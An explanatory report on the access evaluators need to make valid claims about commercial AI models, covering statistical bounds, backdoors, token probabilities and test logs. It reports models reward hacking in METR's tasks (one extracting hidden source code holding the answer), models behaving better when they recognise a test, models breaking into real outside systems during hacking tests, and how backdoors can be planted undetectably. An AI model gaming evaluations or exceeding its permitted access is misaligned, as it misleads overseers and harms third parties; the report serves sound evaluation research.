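# What access evaluators need to make valid claims about commercial AI models

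## Who tests commercial AI models and what their claims assert

An AI evaluation consists of a test of an AI model and a report of the results. The companies that sell the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish evaluations when they release a product. Government institutes, non-profit groups, contractors and academics also publish evaluations. People act on these reports. For example, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating Claims About AI* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already uses scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) to sort models by risk. Few readers can repeat the tests, and evaluators have often seen only part of what they tested.

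In this report, the developer is the company that trains a model and controls access to it. An evaluator is anyone who tests the model and reports on it, including the developer's own staff.

### What gets tested

A model is a neural network, made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Customers usually use a model as part of a system, in which other software adds standing instructions, filters, and tools such as a web browser. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so the version an outside group tests in March may differ from the one on sale in April.

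Safeguards are the measures that limit what users can get from a model. Developers build some into the weights, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests, and add others around the model, as filters on its inputs and outputs. They report their tests and safeguards in a system card, a document they publish with the release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare the system card to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and an independent auditor checks.

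These distinctions affect how to interpret a result. A chatbot might not answer a question about a pathogen because of a filter, refusal training, an instruction in its system prompt, or a lack of knowledge. Only a lack of knowledge would show a limit on what the model can do.

### Who does the testing

The developer's own team usually has the most access, but it also has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

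A small group of private specialists outside the company, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, also tests models, and many of them concentrate on particular risks. Their access varies from job to job. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several arrangements. For GPT-5, outside groups applied their own methods to early checkpoints. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested versions with and without safeguards, and several groups could read the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. In another experiment, OpenAI trained gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to be as dangerous as possible. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure for that, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of running tests themselves.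 OpenAI also recruits subject experts. One panel tried its own biological scenarios on a model version that refuses nothing, then scored how much the answers would help an expert and how much they would help a novice. OpenAI offers to pay all these assessors, though some decline, and it reviews what they publish.

Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, and Brundage and colleagues cite those tests as examples of comparatively deep access. Everyone else tests the product on sale. According to the same account, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025.

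A newer kind of evaluator works inside the company that develops the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 frontier developers committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

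### Three depths of access to the model

Query access, or black-box access, lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs. Partial internal access, or grey-box access, adds some internal signals or controls, such as the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) or a limited form of fine-tuning (further training on examples the evaluator supplies). Weight-level access, or white-box access, lets the evaluator read and change activations, the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer. It also allows unrestricted fine-tuning and the use of gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output.

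An evaluator can have weight-level access without receiving the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) coined the phrase "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy it. Judging by their list of techniques, the evaluator loses nothing else, so this arrangement can support the same claims as having the weights.

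Papers disagree about which privileges count as black-box, grey-box or white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count reasoning traces and model versions without refusal training as black-box privileges. Brundage and colleagues put reasoning traces under grey-box access and versions without refusal training in a separate class, with source code and company documents. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues allow a basic form under grey-box. It would therefore be better for evaluators to list their actual privileges, since "we had grey-box access" tells the reader rather little.

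Depth is only one dimension of access. Charnock and colleagues separate it from information about the model (its training data, the developer's internal results, how the safeguards work) and from time. An evaluator could hold the weights and still not know whether the test questions were in the training data. Two evaluators with query access would both describe it as black-box, even if one could use it freely for two months and the other shared a single connection with other testers and hit its usage cap within days. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the second situation is common. Existing schemes combine these dimensions into graded access or assurance levels, but they presuppose some agreement on what the access is for.

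### What the claims assert

Published claims about commercial models come in roughly six forms. They differ in what would prove them and in what would prove them wrong.

| What the claim asserts | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | It finds errors that testers planted in a laboratory protocol | No single failure; only evidence that the successes were luck or outside help |
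| The model cannot do X | It cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon | One success |
| The model does X at a given rate | It answers 80% of a type of science question correctly | A larger or fairer sample with a clearly different rate |
| Model A beats model B | A completes more programming tasks than B | A rerun on equal terms in which B does as well |
| The safeguards withstand an attack | The filters stop a stated class of trick prompts | One prompt of that class that gets through |
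| The company's practices are sound | Staff monitor all internal use of the model | A record or an incident showing that they do not |

The claims in the first two rows require very different evidence. "The model can do X" means that the model does X for at least one input under the stated conditions, so an evaluator can prove it by producing such an input and checking that the output really is X. "The model cannot do X" means that the model fails for every input, and a thousand failures show only that it fails for those thousand. Evaluators cannot test every input. If a model's vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just twenty tokens, and real prompts run to many thousands. Casper and colleagues conclude that evaluators must rely on rules of thumb about which inputs to try. The tools, the number of attempts and the skill of the person prompting the model also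 vary. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

An evaluator's failure to find a dangerous ability is evidence that the model lacks it, and the evidence is stronger if the test was more likely to find the ability. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task, and an evaluator then reports that it could not get the model to do it. If the test would have caught the ability nine times in ten, the reader's estimate should drop to about 9%. If the test would have caught it three times in ten, the estimate should drop only to about 41%. The evaluator may publish the same sentence in both cases. Access strongly affects how likely a test is to catch an ability, because an evaluator who can switch off refusals, read the reasoning or fine-tune the model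 has more ways to find it.

Charnock and colleagues define false negatives as dangerous capabilities that are present but go undetected, and false positives as cases in which evaluators overestimate such capabilities. Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives. More time and context also help reduce false positives, since the evaluator can rerun a surprising result before publishing it.

A single example proves that a model "can do X" only for the X it actually did, so somebody must check that the output really is X to rule out false positives. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then offers them London, Paris, Rome or Vientiane. Choosing correctly from the list is easier and is evidence of something else; even a guesser would be right a quarter of the time. Similarly, she notes that spotting errors planted in published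 laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help somebody rescue a failed experiment.

A rate holds for a particular set of tasks, way of prompting the model and scoring rule, and a finite sample estimates it only within a margin of error. A comparison of two rates is subject to the limits of both. Evaluators' threat models, scoring rules and protocols differ so much that comparing results from different groups can be meaningless, according to Brundage and colleagues.

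A claim that safeguards work is a claim that attackers cannot get past them, and it has the same weakness as other "cannot" claims. Security testers have long known that a real hostile state might break in where a team imitating one failed. The usual remedy is to state what kind of attack was tried and with how much effort, and to limit the claim to that.

The evidence for claims about company practice mostly lies outside the model. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about whether its models try to subvert its control over them. One is that strong tests found no such tendency, which an outsider with good access to the model could examine. Another is that no model ever attempted subversion while in use inside the company, which an outsider can't establish by querying the model because the evidence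 is in the company's logs. Evaluators also need a written claim before they can judge the support for it. Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) criticises the current enthusiasm for auditing on the grounds that companies don't generally make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

### When a claim is valid

An evaluator's claim is valid when it is no stronger than the observations and stated assumptions allow. In educational and psychological testing, where the idea originated, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores. Salaudeen and colleagues apply this idea to AI and stress that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. Their example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. A high score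 largely supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer specialised questions across scientific fields needs more evidence, such as results from medicine or engineering and from questions without a list of options. A high score gives little support to the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning ability.

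A reader can apply the definition by listing what the evaluator observed and assumed, then asking whether the claim could still be false if everything on the list were true. If it could, the evaluator has two honest ways to fix it. The first is to claim less. For example, "three specialists worked for two weeks with the refusal training removed and got nothing they could not find in a textbook" is a valid claim if that is what happened. The second is to state the missing premise, such as that nobody who gets hold of the model will be better at drawing answers out of it than those specialists were, so that readers can see the premise and reject it if they disagree.

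A valid claim can be false because it can rest on a false assumption. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, a statement METR had no means to check. A conclusion that openly relies on such a statement is valid even if the statement is inaccurate.

A claim's validity also doesn't depend on the evaluator's honesty. Sincere people often overclaim, usually because they forget an assumption, so pointing out an overclaim is not an accusation of lying. A company with a strong incentive to make its product look good can still publish a claim that its evidence fully supports.

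Reproducing a test result is different from validating the claim based on it, though the two are easy to confuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes them in its account of how outsiders confirm a developer's work. Replication means running the tests again, which catches coding errors and results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. A holistic review examines the reasoning that leads from the results to the safety conclusion, and the Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws at that stage. Many laboratories could rerun GPQA and get the same score without strengthening the claim about general reasoning. If an evaluator records a model completing a task and the developer then withdraws that checkpoint, the claim that the model completed the task remains valid even though nobody can repeat the test.

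The hardest case for the definition is a claim that was unsupported when it was made but later turns out to be true. Suppose an evaluator with ordinary public access sends a chatbot 200 requests for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. The chatbot refuses every one, and the evaluator reports that the model cannot help with the procedure. A year later, the developer gives another group a version without the refusal training, months to work on it, and permission to fine-tune it. That group finds that the model does not know the procedure, so the first evaluator's claim was correct.

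The first claim was still invalid by the definition, which seems right. A model that knew the procedure perfectly and had good refusal training would have produced the same 200 refusals, so evaluators could not use them to determine whether this model knew it. The second group's finding supports its own claim, within the limits of its search, but does not validate the first group's method. Anyone who takes the lucky outcome as evidence that the method works will use it on the next model, which may know the procedure.

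If an evaluator's quick verdicts had held up in 19 out of 20 cases, that record would be some reason to believe the next one. But the record is itself an observation, so the evaluator would have to cite it and add the assumption that the new model resembles the old ones. The evaluator with 200 refusals cited no such record.

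## What querying a model and reading its answers can establish

If a model refuses all 200 dangerous requests in a test, evaluators can estimate an upper limit on how often requests of that kind succeed, using the same calculation medical researchers use when a drug trial finds no side effects. The refusals do not show that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose each query independently has the same probability p of producing a failure, such as a harmful answer. The chance that n queries produce no failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures are observed, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

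Dividing 3 by the number of queries gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.5% for the 200 refusals and 0.3% for 1,000 queries with no failures. The 95% confidence in this bound means that if the true failure rate were higher than 0.3%, 1,000 queries would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6 divided by the number of queries.

If a popular model answered 100 million queries a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 failures a day. The 1,000 clean queries don't rule out that rate.

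| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Clean queries needed | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 100 |

Publicly available safety benchmarks are near the top of this table. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight of them, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the model fails less often than that.

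Kaur also defends benchmarks against people who consider them worthless. A run of 520 prompts with no failures favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, which is strong evidence. The same run favours a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Benchmarks of this size can therefore support claims about common failures, such as a chatbot often giving in to crude requests, but they provide little evidence about rare catastrophic ones.

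### How the assumptions fail

The bound covers only queries drawn the way the evaluator drew them, so it applies to customers' queries only if the test queries resemble them. A model might fail on every request in Welsh, and a million English queries without a failure would not reveal it. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to each other and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users. The benchmarks may be closer to what attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

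Attackers also make evaluation harder because they choose their queries. An attacker who finds one prompt that works can reuse it and share it. The attacker's chance of success then depends on that prompt's success rate, which an average over the evaluator's prompts does little to predict.

Answers may not be independent when test writers produce many prompts from a few templates. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand prompts then provide about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean run easier to get by luck.

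Repeated answers to one prompt aren't independent evidence about other prompts. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. A reader can estimate from this that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would produce at least one such answer in five tries. A user would care about the share of answers that are bad, but nobody can calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of bad answers. Sampling each prompt only once is also a problem, because a single answer can be unrepresentative. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer matched the majority verdict of twenty answers only 92.5% of the time.

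The model must also behave the same way in tests as in use. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A model may also recognise a test on its own and behave better during it. More queries don't solve either problem. If the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, three million queries without a failure can bound its failure rate only in tests it recognises.

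The bound of 3/n also assumes that every failure is detected. If the scoring software catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of a trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to a safety test with no recorded harms.

### Rare triggers and planted backdoors

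Some failures depend on a feature that rarely appears in tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested almost entirely in clear weather and then sold to someone who lives where it snows. If the feature appears in a fraction ε of test queries, an evaluator needs about 3/ε queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the same rule as in the clean-run calculation.

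Until the evaluator's queries include a trigger, the results can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. For example, two models might give identical answers except on triggers, but in real use the first never fails and the second fails half the time. An evaluator who has met no trigger has the same transcript from both, so must give both the same estimated failure rate. That estimate will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of them. Srivastava proves a general version of this argument and extends it to evaluators who choose each query based on earlier answers. If the triggers are scattered among the inputs without any pattern, choosing queries cleverly is no more likely to find one than choosing at random.

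That is a worst case. Snow follows a pattern, and a tester who thinks of snow can test for it in an afternoon. Expert testers search in this way, and when a good tester finds nothing, that can be much stronger evidence than a clean benchmark. Suppose that a testing campaign draws out a dangerous behaviour 90% of the time from models with an unacceptable level of risk and 10% of the time from acceptable ones. By Kaur's formula, one campaign that finds nothing favours the acceptable level by 9 to 1. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence if the unacceptable rate were 0.1% and the acceptable rate 0.05%.

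A campaign counts as one trial even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the one before. Evaluators also have to measure the 90% success rate by running the same campaign on a model known to have the ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed with them, so readers rarely know how strongly a failed search suggests that the ability is absent.

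Search does not help against a trigger designed to be unguessable. A backdoor is a hidden condition, planted during training, that makes a model misbehave on inputs only the attacker knows how to make. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier builds in a check for a digital signature, a string that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier can then guarantee approval by altering a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to insert a valid signature.

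However long the bank tests the model, it would have to forge a digital signature to find even one application on which the model differs from an honest one, and cryptographers believe that no efficient program can do that. Samples of doctored applications would not help the bank make a new one. Hiding a backdoor from queries requires assuming only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a backdoor that no detection algorithm can find, even with unlimited computing power.

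These proofs show what a dishonest trainer could do, and they are not evidence that any commercial model has such a backdoor. They do show that querying alone, however extensive, cannot establish that a model has no backdoor. Having the weights would not always be enough either, because Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors in some simple networks that an efficient tester cannot detect even with the weights and the training data.

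Backdoors are harder to hide when the attacker has less control over training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If ordinary training can learn the trigger from those examples, a defender can learn it by running the same training on the same number of labelled examples. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. However, Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and a set of known triggers, and an evaluator with query access normally has neither.

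### What token probabilities add

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Ordinary users see only the token picked. Some interfaces also return the probabilities, usually as logarithms called "logprobs".

Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-token answer with probability 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who can see that token's probability needs only one query to learn this. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the forbidden one, and about a million to estimate its rate to within roughly a tenth. Token probabilities can also be used for longer answers, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. For example, ten tokens with a probability of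 40% each make a text with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. To compute this, the evaluator must be able to supply the text so far and read the probability of the next token.

The result is exact only for one prompt and one wording. Most harmful instructions can be worded in thousands of ways, so the probability of any one wording may be far below the probability of getting the instructions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that when the model answers a multiple-choice question in its first token, using token probabilities removes the random variation that sampling answers adds to the score. In its worked example, this cuts the variance by two-thirds compared with sampling one answer per question. But if the model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer depends on the particular reasoning it wrote, so the evaluator has to go back to sampling.

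Probabilities are still useful for finding prompts that are close to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to draw out a specific harmful text about making a dangerous substance. They fitted a curve to the ten riskiest prompts to show how risk grows as prompts get rarer, then extended it to predict the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Simply counting failures might have found none among the 900 prompts.

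The method also worked when Jones and colleagues estimated each prompt's risk by sampling at least 100 answers to it, so it does not strictly need token probabilities, though sampling takes much more compute. It does need test prompts from the same source as the real ones, and the team did not study what happens when the sources differ. Other ways of estimating rare behaviour can fail without warning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that one family of methods, which searches for inputs that trigger the behaviour, often finds none for the rarest behaviours and so gives an estimate of zero.

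Outside evaluators are losing this kind of access. Commercial interfaces that return probabilities commonly list only the 20 most likely tokens, according to the survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), and a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 may not be among them. The evaluator can still calculate an upper limit on that token's probability. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) explains that the hidden tokens share whatever probability the listed ones leave over. If the 20 listed tokens add up to 99.95%, no hidden token can have more than 0.05%.

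Some of the best-known models do not return token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google returned them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped from version 3.0 Pro onwards, and that Anthropic has never returned them for Claude. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message for OpenAI's GPT-5 series stating that reasoning models do not support them. Jones and colleagues ran their forecasts on Claude models, but most of the team worked at Anthropic.

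### Whether query access is enough for an audit

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is insufficient for rigorous audits. They give five reasons:

1. Evaluators have to guess which inputs to try, so they miss unusual failures, including backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).
2. Queries go to the whole system, so the evaluator can't study the model separately from its filters.
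3. The results depend on which inputs the evaluator chose, and they can mislead. A system might pass statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.
4. Explanations based on queries are unreliable, and a model's own account of its reasons often does not match how it reached its answer.
5. Finding a failure by querying gives little guidance on how to fix it.

They add that deeper access helps with each of these, and conclude that audits need more than queries when the stakes are high enough to require close scrutiny. More generally, a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The 3/n bound doesn't contradict this, since it depends on assumptions about sampling, independence and how the model behaves when tested.

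The argument also assumes that an audit should do all five of these things. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators and writes the blog mathbabe, rejected that premise in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She thinks an audit should determine whether a system is harming people, and engineers should work out where the fault lies, why it arose and how to fix it. In her view, an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. She also considers explanations of algorithms mostly nonsense, and does not care what a system's reasoning looks like if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

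On the first reason, she says her audits don't use invented inputs. She collects all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people.

O'Neil is right about the kind of claims she audits. If the claim is that a lender's software treated black applicants worse than white ones last year, an auditor can test it on the decisions the claim is about, rather than on test cases that may differ from real use. The system was not being audited when it made those decisions, so it could not have recognised an audit and behaved differently. With enough cases, comparing the decisions can settle the claim without anyone inspecting the software. She is also right that the fifth reason has no bearing on whether a finding is valid, since a doctor can diagnose an illness correctly without being able to cure it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which repeats the complaint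 that queries do not reveal causes, concedes that this limitation may not be pressing for short-term deployment.

However, her answer to the first reason requires more than query access, because it relies on records that companies give her voluntarily or because regulators make them. Someone who can only type questions into a chatbot has no record of how it treated other people. A model that is not yet on sale has no such record, and for the most serious harms it would be unacceptable to wait until one exists.

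Casper and colleagues are right about claims that a model cannot do something, or that its safeguards will withstand determined attackers. Past use is poor evidence for either claim, because the most dangerous user may not have tried the model yet, and one success may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

For these claims, evaluators also can't follow O'Neil in asking whether something happens and leaving engineers to ask why. A refusal is evidence of inability only if the model had no answer to give, so evaluators have to know why it refused. Before giving any verdict, they have to distinguish the model's effect from that of its filters, which takes more than queries to the finished product.

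The dispute over discrimination tests also depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Passing a large set of them supports the claim that the system treated the groups alike in the cases tested, but not that it is free of bias, because a bias in its reasoning could affect the outcome when the applicants change. O'Neil's own remedy is constant monitoring, which replaces one claim about the future with a series of claims about the recent past. That is reasonable for lending, where a regulator can order compensation after finding a problem.

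## Who controls the queries and who keeps the logs

Most outside evaluators reach a commercial model through an interface that runs on the developer's servers. The developer can therefore limit what they send and can record every query and response. Both powers affect what evaluators can validly claim, even when they have far more access than ordinary users.

### Query control

Query control is the power to choose a test's prompts, its sampling settings (such as the amount of randomness or how long the model may reason), the number of runs and the tools the model can use. It also includes the power to block or slow queries. Evaluators and developers usually share this control.

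A cap on queries limits which failure rates an evaluator can rule out. By the 3/n rule, an evaluator allowed 500 queries a day for two weeks cannot show that the failure rate is below about 0.04%, even if the model never fails. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about their arrangements with outside testers. Google DeepMind and xAI gave testers higher limits than customers, while the Chinese developer Z.ai set no limit.

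Caps matter even more in tests of agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this result and recommends describing such a score as performance under a given budget, not as a ceiling. An evaluator whose quota runs out at 10 million tokens can report that the model failed within that budget, but not that it cannot do the task.

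A setting that evaluators can't change limits some claims more than others. If the interface fixes the reasoning time for all users, including customers, the evaluator's results apply to customers, but they don't show what the model would do if the developer later doubled the reasoning time or someone stole the weights.

The harness, the software around the model during a test, raises a similar problem. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own software for coding agents, because a bare harness can hide abilities. GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work in a way that kept the relevant details available. This is good advice as long as Codex remains a minimum, because an attacker can build a harness better suited to the attack. AISI's testers did this when they attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards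 against hacking requests.

Those testers found a single attack pattern that drew out prohibited answers across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied for the test. This finding is valid whoever wrote the requests, since one working attack refutes a claim that the safeguards hold. OpenAI's choice of requests would have mattered much more if the testers had failed. They could then have claimed only that the safeguards held against requests OpenAI had chosen, and OpenAI might have trained its filters on similar ones.

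### Three records of one test

An evaluation can leave three kinds of records. The evaluator's transcripts contain the prompts, the model's answers and, for an agent, each command it issued and the output it got back. The developer's query log is a copy of the evaluator's traffic, made on the developer's servers. Environment logs come from the machines the model acts on and list network connections, changed files and the programs that ran.

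Evaluators want complete transcripts because a score doesn't show how the model got it. They also want complete environment logs because a transcript records only what passed between the model and its harness, which may differ from what happened on the machines. They want to restrict the developer's query log because it contains their test questions.

### How reading transcripts halved an estimate

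METR, one of the private specialists, measures models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each measurement takes six runs per task, or about 1,000 runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide the scores.

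METR added GPT-5.4 to its results in April 2026. The model's scores at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or its scoring. Once METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator with only the pass marks would have published the 13-hour estimate.

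In June, METR (2026) had more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often in METR's standard harness than any public model it had tested. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
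| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks, so the estimate was highly uncertain. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

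Complete transcripts can show that a model cheated, but the evaluator still has to decide how the cheating affects the claim. Counting it as failure makes sense if the claim is that the model can do a programmer's job, but some of the same runs would be evidence of ability if the claim is about what the model could achieve by any means. METR published all three treatments of cheating, so readers can pick the one that fits their question.

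### Why evaluators want to keep their questions private

If a developer can read the test questions, it can train the next model on them, either deliberately or because the log ends up in the training data. Later scores would partly measure memorization of the questions. Questions about hacking or weapons may also be too dangerous to leave on another organisation's servers.

*Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) adds that evaluators have reason to hide their methods as well as their questions. A developer that knows the scoring rule can raise the score without improving what the rule is supposed to measure. For example, if an evaluator will count only the harmful messages a filter catches, the developer can set the filter to block more messages of every kind.

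They compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen installed software that detected the official test from the car's steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and adjusted the emission controls accordingly. An AI developer could do the same by simpler means, because it usually knows who is testing and when, and it runs the servers that answer the queries.

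Developers usually protect evaluators by promising not to store their inputs and outputs, a guarantee often called zero data retention. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI go further, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, and agree not to store or analyse data from outside test runs without the evaluators' express permission. Anthropic told its customers and the public that outside evaluators use an interface with zero data retention. OpenAI said it offered zero data retention before release, on request and where technically feasible. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they neither log nor keep evaluators' inputs and outputs.

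Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify any such promise. Without verification, a claim that the model had never seen the questions depends on the developer's word. Some evaluators therefore hold back their best material. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set, which they accepted might leak, and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

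A non-logging guarantee also doesn't stop a developer from treating the evaluator's traffic differently, because the developer can recognise the account without storing any queries. To check for this, evaluators can run the same tests through an ordinary customer account and compare the results, though they risk a ban.

### Why developers want to watch

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict formally. P is the set of things one party wants to keep from the other, and R is the set of things it needs to learn from the other. The subscript M refers to the developer (the model's owner) and E to the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if P_M overlaps with R_E, meaning that the evaluator needs something the developer wants to keep secret, or if P_E overlaps with R_M, meaning the reverse. If both overlaps exist, the privacy problem is mutual.

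The first overlap clearly includes weights, training data and details of the model's design. The second is less obvious, because a developer doesn't usually need to know the test questions. But the developer does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and protecting whatever it has received. An evaluator who can ask a model without safeguards for help with a weapon could misuse the answers or have them stolen. The simplest way for the developer to get that assurance is to monitor the traffic, which exposes the questions.

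Developers also argue that they could help evaluators more if they knew how the evaluators worked. Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR, then part of an organisation called ARC, find more worrying behaviour in an audit of one of its early models if it had known the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they would instead give evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew. That seems right when a claim's value depends on the evaluator's independence. An evaluator who mainly wants to find as many faults as possible before a launch may reasonably prefer the developer's help.

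A neutral intermediary who can see both sides could provide assurance without exposing the questions, though the developer would have to give up some control. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer chip, might eventually do the same. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method for proving to an evaluator that an interface's operator was keeping no log.

### What the 2026 cybersecurity tests revealed, and when

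In the summer of 2026, several organisations reported that models had broken into, or tried to break into, real outside systems during hacking tests. How long it took anyone to notice depended heavily on which records someone was watching.

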